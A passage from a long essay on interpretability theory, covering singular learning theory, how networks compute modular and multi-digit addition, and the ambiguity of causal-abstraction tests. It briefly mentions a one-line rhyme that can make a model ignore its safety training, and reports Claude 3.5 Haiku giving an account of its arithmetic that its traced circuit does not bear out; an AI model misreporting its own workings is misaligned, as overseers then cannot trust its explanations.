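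The theory correctly predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute size. The Lissajous curves have kinks at the two World Wars because Wikipedia's heavy coverage of those years breaks the symmetry. "May" is out of place among the word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it moves into place when the prompt makes its meaning clear, but the theory does not explain how.

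In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the count for every pair of months with the count expected by chance, which removed all direct information about which months appear together. The embeddings still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also associated with particular seasons, and how often they appear with each month is enough to recover the calendar. Someone who looked for the circle's origin only in sentences that mention two months would therefore miss this other source.

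This comes close to a Type 1 theory for word embeddings. It explains what training computes, which is the strongest patterns in a table of counts, and why. Gradient descent and standard algebra find essentially the same patterns. For Gemma, the prediction was successful, but there is no proof of it.

### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function. The theory measures how much freedom a trained network's weights have, using the volume of the region of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the network's own. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where the exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient.

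Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) give a small example in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. Suppose the excess loss is (u + v)², so that two weights, u and v, affect it only through their sum. The region where the excess loss is below ε is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If the excess loss were u² + v², the region would be a disc with area πε, and λ would be 1. Each independent direction in which the excess loss grows quadratically adds ½ to λ, and a direction that doesn't change the loss adds nothing.

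The main formula concerns an idealised Bayesian learner, which considers all settings of the weights at once and gives more credence to those that fit the data better. Leaving out smaller terms, after n examples it favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest loss in that region. With few examples, a low λ can make up for a high loss. As n grows, the loss matters more, and the learner should jump from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones.

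Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this on a network that squeezes six features into two neurons. In one solution, five features point to the corners of a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth. In another, all six form a hexagon. Chen and colleagues worked out λ and L for both, and the formula then gives F:

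| Solution | λ | L | F, 100 examples | F, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 | 39 | 752 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 44 | 560 |

The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes three more numbers, the sixth feature's two weights and a constant. The pentagon is favored with 100 examples and the hexagon with 10,000. When the researchers sampled weights as a Bayesian learner would, they saw the main jump that the theory predicts.

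The formula does not cover gradient descent, however, which is how engineers train networks. In the same toy network, gradient descent also moved from simple to complex solutions, and the estimated λ jumped up when the loss dropped. Chen and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian transition underlies each of these jumps, but the support for this hypothesis comes from a very small network. If it holds more widely, the theory could help explain how a network computes as well as how accurately it does so. As *Patterning* (2026) explains, λ determines which algorithm a Bayesian learner favours when several reach the same loss.

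The evidence from large models is harder to assess. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) linked λ to the argument about compact descriptions. They proved that, under idealised conditions, the leading term in the description length of a model that fits n examples is about λ log n. They then compressed Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with a higher estimated λ tolerated less compression, and when the weights were compressed by rounding, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. But nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, so they were comparing one indirect measure with another.

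Ji and colleagues give a reason to distrust such estimates. Researchers estimate λ by moving the weights at random many times and averaging the rise in loss. In Pythia-1B, the standard method moved each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer came from the neighbourhood of the trained network.

Ji and colleagues kept their samples closer and chose a task, matching brackets, for which they had already identified a circuit by intervening on the model. They followed the model's 144 components through 154 stages of training and tested whether the loss around a component became more sharply curved as the component mattered more to the answer. The median correlation between the two changes was 0.51, but much of this reflected a trend across the whole model. They acknowledge that one cannot tell from such measurements alone which computation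 a change reflects.

### The comparison with a gas

Supporters of structural explanation often compare a network to a gas, which physicists can describe with a few variables. Lillicrap and Kording rejected this comparison for brains. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and retain traces of past events only briefly, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of events since the animal's birth. Much the same seems true of a neuron in a trained network, whose weights result from its whole training.

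The point about swapping is weaker for artificial networks. Swapping two neurons in an ordinary layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Theorists who study extremely wide networks therefore describe a layer by the distribution of activity among its neurons, much as physicists describe a gas by the distribution of molecular speeds. Simon and colleagues report that many theorists believe real networks approximate infinitely wide ones, though nobody has yet made this belief precise or proved it.

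Memory is a more serious difficulty. Cagnetta and Karkada and their colleagues handle it by including statistics of the training data in their laws, so that γ, β and σ have roughly the same role as temperature does for a gas. This works for quantities that depend on only a few statistics, but it cannot recover a network's knowledge of balloons, because no small set of statistics contains that knowledge.

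*Interpretability through two lenses* is more hopeful and looks for "emergent simplicities", simple regularities that arise from many interacting parts. The post cites findings that many networks follow similar paths during training, and that a linear transformation can align the representations of different models. Simon and colleagues add that image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. If networks with different histories end up so alike, their histories may matter less than Lillicrap and Kording's objection suggests. But Simon and colleagues also cite work in which the apparent convergence of representations depends crucially on how one measures similarity.

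The author hopes for a law of language models comparable to the second law of thermodynamics. One commenter objected that any single large-scale variable would miss the events that safety researchers most need to prevent. If a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its safety training, an average over millions of weights will not reveal the weakness. The author replied that a law could be a useful guide without being precise, just as physics rules out perpetual motion, and agreed that features and circuits are also worth studying. This seems a fair answer, but it leaves the rhyme's effect unexplained.

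### Why this network gave this answer

Laws about averages are of little help in explaining why a particular network gave a particular answer. Two networks trained by the same recipe from different random weights have the same predicted loss, even if one gets a certain question right and the other gets it wrong. This limitation matters more for networks than for gases, because people want explanations of particular answers, while hardly anyone needs to know why a particular molecule hit the wall of its container. Simon and colleagues concede that their learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer important questions of meaning on its own.

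Karkada and colleagues suggest dividing interpretability into two research programmes, one to predict how representations arise and one to describe how they work together to produce behaviour. The months show how the two could fit together. A model that stores the months on a circle could find the month five months after November by turning five-twelfths of the way round, to April. The symmetry in the word counts explains why the circle is there. To find out whether the model uses it for this question, researchers would have to intervene on the activations, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California. If the model answered "March", the theory of the circle would not explain the error.

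## Whether learned procedures are short algorithms or collections of rules of thumb

Language models represent the months as points on a circle, but at least one model does not add months by moving around that circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, as it answered questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. A simple geometric shape in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence about how the model produces its answers.

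Arithmetic is useful for studying learned procedures because the theory of the task is undisputed. Addition has a Type 1 theory, and schoolchildren learn a short algorithm for it. If a network adds by an equally short algorithm, a compact description can cover its steps as well as its outputs. But a network could instead combine hundreds of rules of thumb, each right about one aspect of the answer, such as that two odd numbers have an even sum. Researchers have reported both kinds of procedure, sometimes in the same model.

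### Adding on a clock

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 113 and then worked out how they did it. Each was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with one layer and more than 200,000 weights. The main network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these, but needed roughly 10,000 passes through them to get the other sums right as well. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

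The network's method is easiest to follow with 5 + 9 modulo 12:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per unit, and store the cosine and sine of the angle. The number 5 becomes 150°, or (−0.87, 0.5), and 9 becomes 270°, or (0, −1).
2. Add the angles with two identities from school trigonometry. The cosine of the sum is cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which is (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5. The sine is sin a cos b + cos a sin b, which is (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°.
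3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its own angle and 60°. The number 2 sits at exactly 60°, so it gets the highest score, 1.

One clock gives the right answer by a narrow margin, since 1 and 3 both score 0.87. A second clock that moves 150° per unit puts neighbouring numbers far apart, so adding the two scores widens the margin.

| Possible answer | Clock at 30° per unit | Clock at 150° per unit | Total |
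|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five clocks, which differed in how many times they went round as the input ran from 0 to 112. Of its 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a single clock. When the researchers replaced the network's output scores with the sum of five waves that the method predicts, the loss fell to about a fifth, and very few descriptions of a trained network outperform the network in this way. Removing any one of the clocks' five frequencies from the outputs made the network worse, while removing all other frequencies made it better.

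The researchers also tracked the clocks as they formed. For about 1,400 passes the network only memorised answers. Over the next 8,000 the clocks grew steadily, although performance on new sums hardly changed. During this time the network contained both a list of memorised answers and a growing short algorithm. The sudden improvement came last, when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

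### One algorithm or several

In the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that under some training settings a network learns a different method from the clock. They named it the "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes it as averaging the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For 5 and 9, the average of (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1) is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies in the direction of 210°. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, the average lies in the opposite direction, at 30°. Doubling either angle and ignoring full turns gives 60°, the angle for 2. Each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc. The method works poorly for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read.

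Zhong and colleagues even found clock and pizza algorithms in the same network. This counts against the hope of Olah and colleagues that similar circuits form in different networks.

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one split a modular sum into sums with smaller moduli. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine a sum modulo 12. For 5 + 9, both remainders are 2. The numbers below 12 that leave 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave 2 when divided by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so 5 + 9 equals 2 modulo 12.

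This does not work for a prime such as 113, which cannot be split into smaller factors. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks use an approximate version. Each clock's neurons respond to a set of answers that nearly coincide on that clock, and only the correct answer gets a strong response on every clock. The clock and pizza algorithms differ only in how they compute which set an answer belongs to.

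One can make any two methods look alike by describing them vaguely enough, so this claim needs predictions that could fail. The main one concerns the number m of clocks. If their frequencies are random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. With ρ at one half and δ at one tenth, four clocks are enough for n = 113 and twelve for n = 1,000,000. The number of clocks should therefore grow roughly with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks over a wide range of prime and composite moduli, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well. With a modulus of 66, the networks also preferred frequencies that divide it exactly, as the original theorem would suggest.

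The theory does not account for the simplest networks, which have one hidden layer and no trainable code for the inputs, and which learn about n/2 frequencies instead. Adding either a layer or a trainable code reduces this number, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) supports their unification on other grounds, by showing that the pizza's disc is a flattened projection of a torus, the doughnut-shaped surface on which two independent angles specify a point.

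Whether the networks have learned one algorithm or two thus depends partly on how much detail the description includes. The shared algorithm explains why clocks and pizzas both work and how many frequencies they need. The more detailed description is needed to explain which sums are hardest for a pizza network, because only pizzas have trouble with opposite numbers.

### An algorithm hidden by the wrong labels

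Nguyen (2026) showed in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that networks trained on modular multiplication had looked disordered only because the numbers were listed in the wrong order. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) had reported that these networks use all the frequencies about equally, whereas networks trained on addition use a handful.

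When divided by 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 occurs once. We can therefore label each number with its exponent, which gives 2 the label 2 and 6 the label 3. To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we add their labels to get 5, and the number with that label is also 5. This is correct, since 12 leaves 5 when divided by 7. Multiplying these numbers modulo 7 is the same as adding their labels, with the sum wrapping round at 6.

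Nguyen relabelled the inputs of a network that multiplies modulo 113 in the same way. Four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their activity at a single frequency, compared with none under the ordinary labels. The pattern recurred for ten different primes and in about 80% of networks with different random starting weights. Unlike Nanda and colleagues, Nguyen only inspected the weights and activations and did not test the pattern by removing frequencies, but such a sharp change would be unlikely to arise by chance.

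Marr warned that the theory in a program may be hard to see, and this network is a clear example. Its spectrum seemed to show that it had no short description, until Nguyen chose better variables. Nguyen could use well-known algebra to find the relabelling that turns multiplication into addition. Most investigators lack such a guide, and nobody has one for how a network should recognise sarcasm.

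### A bag of heuristics

The small networks learned only arithmetic, whereas language models learn it from ordinary text along with everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They tested the models on short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number was a single token.

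To find the important components, they replaced each component's activation with its activation on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. They then kept the important components and replaced all other activations with average values. In Llama3-8B, the remaining circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance, on a measure based on the score of the right answer. In the circuit's later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) accounted for most of the performance, or 3,200 neurons in total for each operation. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for an operation were important only for that operation.

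Most of these neurons respond to a pattern that a person can describe. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even. No single rule gives the answer, but together they can. Suppose that for 226 − 68 one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of even numbers, a third raises those of numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and a fourth raises those of numbers from 140 to 165. The only number whose score all four raise is 158, the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

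They sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types and tested the result by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Switching off neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem also reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of heuristic neurons whose rules did not apply. On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they contributed less to the right answer, so a shortage of rules does not seem to cause the errors.

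Training also looked different from grokking. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics accumulated gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, and disabling them severely impaired the model's arithmetic at every stage tested. There was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

The experiments leave little doubt that these neurons matter, but it is less clear whether they are only a collection of separate rules of thumb. Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories by looking at the neurons, and they counted a neuron as matching a rule if the two overlapped by more than 60%. They acknowledge that people tend to impose their own abstractions on models. A neuron that responds to every fifth number could also be either an isolated rule of thumb or one part of a clock algorithm.

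### A helix and two paths

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found similar clocks in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They represented each number by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and on a straight line that tracks its size. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combined shape a helix.

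For 36 + 59, the two numbers lie at 216° and 324° on the circle that repeats every 10, where each unit is 36°. These angles add up to 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, each unit is 3.6°, and the angles of 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the position of 95. The short circles are useful because the activations are noisy. An error of 10° shifts the answer by almost three units on the circle that repeats every 100, but by less than a third of a unit on the one that repeats every 10.

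To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers replaced the real activations for a number with the closest fit to the helix. This restored the right answer nearly as well as the real activations did, scoring 7.21 against 8.34 on their measure. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions scored 6.13. They then found that attention heads, which move information between words, copy the two numbers' helices to the end of the prompt. The next layers build a helix for the sum, and the last layers turn it into an answer.

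Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step, in which they suspect the model uses the trigonometric identities to combine the two helices. They note that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate it either. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore allow that the clock may be only one of several methods that work together.

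Researchers at Anthropic saw such a combination in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds the same two numbers, 36 and 59. They worked with features instead of neurons, using the substitute model that *Circuit Tracing* describes. One path estimated the sum, leading from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. A parallel path found the last digit, leading from a feature for 6 + 9 to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

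The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a memorised table, but the model also uses it in text that isn't written as a sum. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the next time should end in 5. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, because the volume number and the journal's founding date together imply a year that ends in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998, which could not have happened if the model had simply memorised "36 + 59".

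When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The traced circuit contained nothing like this method. The model presumably learned to write such explanations from human-written text, separately from learning to add.

### How far the accounts agree

Rules of thumb, helices and parallel paths partly describe the same thing. For example, a neuron that follows the circle of ten is active for sums with a certain last digit. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the helix. It also closely resembles Anthropic's features for last digits.

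The best evidence for a connection comes from the experiments on months. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer, that compute sums. The neurons fall into separate groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and each group writes its result onto the circle with the same period. Disabling all 28 reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the rest of the layer's neurons instead reduced it only to 86%. The group with period 2 has one neuron for odd sums and one for even sums. Without this pair, the model's guesses spread to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

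The model uses nearly the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. To show that these neurons carry an ordinary sum, the researchers copied activations from the question about six months after August into a plain addition problem. The model then tended to output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Using the same method on questions about months that the model had answered wrongly, they found that it had still computed the correct sum in 63% of the trials. In those trials, the error came later, when the model converted the sum to a month.

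In this model, many of the rules of thumb look like components of a single scheme. The evidence is limited because the researchers had to amplify the circles tenfold to steer the model's answers, probably missed some neurons with long periods, and did not explain how the model converts 14 to February. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of what their models use. Rules about ranges, such as 150 to 180, fit the scheme less obviously, although a line or a circle with a long period could produce them.

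Other models may add differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, periodic structure depends on how numbers are split into tokens. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) affects which representations emerge. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. The largest model of known size in these studies has 70 billion weights, so the much larger models of 2026 may not add in the same way. The form of the question may also matter. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same heuristic neurons serve symbols, word problems and code, and cites evidence that models first convert a word problem into an abstract operation and then compute it.

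### Where long sums go wrong

A list of heuristics explains more than a textbook algorithm if it also explains the model's mistakes. Long sums are a good test because a model writes its answer from left to right, so it must compute the carry into each column before it has written any of the columns further right.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, 10,000 problems that each add three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity:

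Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of the answer, 651.

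If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, it should make most of its errors where Φ is close to a whole number. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and Φ is 0.98, the estimate reaches 1 about a third of the time and the digit comes out one too high. When Φ is 0.5, this almost never happens. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in the model's errors. The activations for wrong answers also tended to lie between the clusters for neighbouring digits.

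Smolensky thought that symbolic rules hold only approximately in networks and that a theory should cover where they break down. The carrying rule fits that idea well. "The model adds the columns and carries" is a short and mostly accurate description of Qwen3-4B, and Φ predicts where the description fails.

### A thousand rules from one sentence

Researchers also found both an orderly representation and many local rules in a model trained on the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board. They could still read the position of the discs from its activations, and when they altered the represented position, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Nikankin and colleagues cite later work that found the model predicts legal moves using many heuristics.

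These findings are compatible. In this game, a player may put a disc on an empty square if a straight line from it crosses one or more of the opponent's discs, with no gaps, and then reaches one of the player's own. On an eight-by-eight board, this rule covers 1,036 patterns, one for each combination of square, direction and number of enclosed discs. A network with one detector per pattern and an accurate record of the board would never mistake an illegal move for a legal one, but someone who examined the detectors one at a time would see only local rules.

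Finding many rules therefore does not rule out a shorter description of them. Nikankin and colleagues point out that heuristics can be enough for legal moves in a board game, but that no heuristic is likely to cover every possible result in arithmetic. Even so, if a family of arithmetic neurons differed only in period and angle, a short rule would generate the whole long list of them, as with the Othello patterns.

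### What kind of theory a list of rules is

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of understanding in a model. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms features that unite the many appearances of one thing, and it understands the state of the world when it connects features into facts. At the highest level, principled understanding, it stops relying on a collection of memorised facts and finds a circuit that connects them. Their clearest example is networks that grok. They cite evidence that such a network's measured complexity rises while it memorises and falls just as it begins to generalise.

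Claude 3.5 Haiku does not fit neatly into this scheme, because its addition combines a memorised table with a rough estimate. Beckmann and Queloz argue that such parallel mechanisms make a model's understanding radically different from ours. For arithmetic, the contrast may be smaller than they suggest. People also check a sum by its rough size, and the school method relies on a memorised table of a hundred sums, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. Unlike Haiku's method, the school method works for numbers of any length and follows its steps in a fixed order, so we can say which step produced which digit.

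Parallel mechanisms make a model's answer harder to explain. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled one type of rule, the model still solved most of the problems to which the rule applied, because other rules favoured the same answers. The explanation "The model answered 158 because the result lay between 150 and 180" is therefore true but incomplete, since many similar statements are equally true and none of them alone is the reason.

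A list of heuristics is still a semantic explanation, since each item describes what a neuron responds to and which answers it favours. It is also a Type 2 theory if nothing shorter describes the whole collection. To a first approximation, the rules' effects on each answer's score simply add up and the network chooses the answer with the highest score, so the explanation's length comes from the list itself. The account is Type 2 if 3,200 neurons follow 3,200 unrelated rules, but much closer to Type 1 if most of them read a few circles at different angles.

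At present the answer lies between the two, as Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on GPT-J illustrates. They described 4,587 important neurons with formulas built from the same four periods. When they replaced the neurons' real inputs with these formulas, the model kept about 75% of its performance. The corresponding formulas for Nanda and colleagues' small network caused no loss of performance. The GPT-J formulas contain about 27 fitted numbers per neuron, or roughly 124,000 in total. That is far fewer than the nearly 19 million input weights they replace, and a person can learn the scheme in a few minutes, but the table of which circle each neuron responds to, and at what angle, is still far too long to read.

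## Whether the features found belong to the network or to the method

The formulas that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's neurons may match because the neurons follow the four periods, or partly because a formula with about 27 adjustable numbers can match many other patterns too. The same doubt applies to any semantic explanation, because someone who has an explanation in mind and enough freedom in matching it to a network may find it there whether or not the network works that way.

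### Testing an algorithm by swapping its steps

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines precisely what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. It treats the network and the algorithm as causal models, which consist of variables, each with a function that computes it from earlier ones. In a network, the variables are the activations. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a chosen value, and later variables change accordingly.

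Let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second map ω does the same for interventions. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

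Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, which work as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on one input, the source, and note the value of an intermediate variable V.
2. Run the algorithm on another input, the base, with V set to the noted value. The output is the prediction.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations that supposedly encode V.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite those activations with the recorded ones, and compare its output with the prediction.

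Replacing Texas with California was a test of this kind. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of all pairs of base and source for which the network's output matches the prediction. A score of 1 means that every pair matches. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that for large language models, researchers aim only for an approximate match and use this score to measure it.

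Neurons that encode one variable usually encode others too, so researchers first convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, using a reversible function called an alignment map. They then overwrite one coordinate, leave the others unchanged and convert back. The most common method, distributed alignment search, automatically adjusts the map until these changes produce the predicted outputs.

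### Two algorithms that fit one network

A small example shows how two different algorithms can both get a perfect score. A network receives three bits, a, b and c, and computes whether an odd number of them are 1. The XOR operation, written x ⊕ y, gives 1 if exactly one of x and y is 1. The network's middle layer has three neurons. One computes p = a ⊕ b, one copies c, and one copies a. The output is p ⊕ c, so nothing later in the network uses the copy of a.

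Algorithm 1 computes V = a ⊕ b and then V ⊕ c. Algorithm 2 computes W = b ⊕ c and then a ⊕ W. Both give the right answer for all eight inputs, but only Algorithm 1 describes how we built the network, which never compares b with c.

Algorithm 1 passes the test if we swap p. For Algorithm 2, we re-express the layer as w, c and a, where w = p ⊕ c ⊕ a. This map is reversible because p = w ⊕ c ⊕ a. The two occurrences of a cancel, so w always equals b ⊕ c. The table shows one swap for each algorithm. The values of a, b and c are 1, 0 and 0 in the base, and 0, 1 and 0 in the source.

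| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value taken from the source | V = 1 | W = 1 |
| Predicted output | 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 | 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 |
| Neurons p, c and a after the swap | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Network's output, p ⊕ c | 1 | 0 |

The two algorithms make different predictions and the network fulfils both. It does so for all 64 pairs of base and source.

The second swap works because it changes w while holding c and a fixed. This forces p to change, and the idle copy of a supplies the information needed to change p correctly. If we deleted that copy, the network would give the same answers, but no map of the layer could make Algorithm 2 fit.

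Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar circuit, which computes its whole answer in one step but matches a two-step algorithm after a change of variables. They are willing to say that it implements the two-step algorithm, but they doubt that this explains much.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

We designed that network to cause trouble. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed a ⊕ b.

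The researchers tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits that still gave every right answer after the rest of the network was removed, and asked which logical operation each neuron in the circuit could represent. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that passed the swap test perfectly. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed, with 159 ways of placing them in the network.

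As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the counts, at least up to four operations, perhaps because the network then had fewer spare neurons. But a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

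These counts exaggerate the disagreement. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues list in full, the output neuron computes "not P" under some readings and "Q and not P" under others, where P and Q are what the two neurons before it represent. These differ only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens when that network runs normally. A researcher could find out which operation the neuron computes by forcing both earlier neurons into that state.

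The second strategy already uses interventions and is far more selective. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues listed all 56 formulas up to a certain depth that compute XOR, and only four passed. At least two of the four rely on the same two facts, whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. Other differences are notational. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a variable that does nothing turns any faithful circuit into another faithful circuit.

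Some rival explanations are also incomplete versions of the same explanation. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two neurons, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Each neuron gives the right output with the other switched off, and preferring the smaller circuit does not help because the two are equally small. If a researcher keeps the input at 0 and switches A on, the output becomes 1, which nobody would predict from B alone. Switching B on instead refutes the account that mentions only A, so only the account with both neurons fits both results.

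Large models contain duplicate circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B in which several interchangeable pathways produced the same answer at the same time. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

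Other differences between circuits are more serious. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst has to make when looking for a circuit, using only defensible options. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so some must misdescribe the network. A published circuit therefore needs to be checked against the circuits that other reasonable choices produce.

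### Matching any algorithm to any network

The maps allowed in the test matter even more than the choice of circuit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task gets a perfect score on every network that performs the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. One can list the possible inputs one after another, as one can list all finite texts.
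2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

The proof constructs the map as an enormous lookup table. A single real number can encode the entire input, so the map can encode the input in every coordinate. Overwriting one coordinate then creates a combination of values that no ordinary input produces. To each such combination, the map assigns unused activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

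In practice nobody can build this table, so the researchers trained neural networks as flexible maps to see how close they could get. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. A competent model completes the sentence with "Juana". The algorithm uses the order in which the names occur to choose the right one.

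A map could also match the algorithm to the two smallest models, which never learned this task. The match even got a perfect score on untrained models with random weights. Those models cannot contain the algorithm, so the map must have supplied it.

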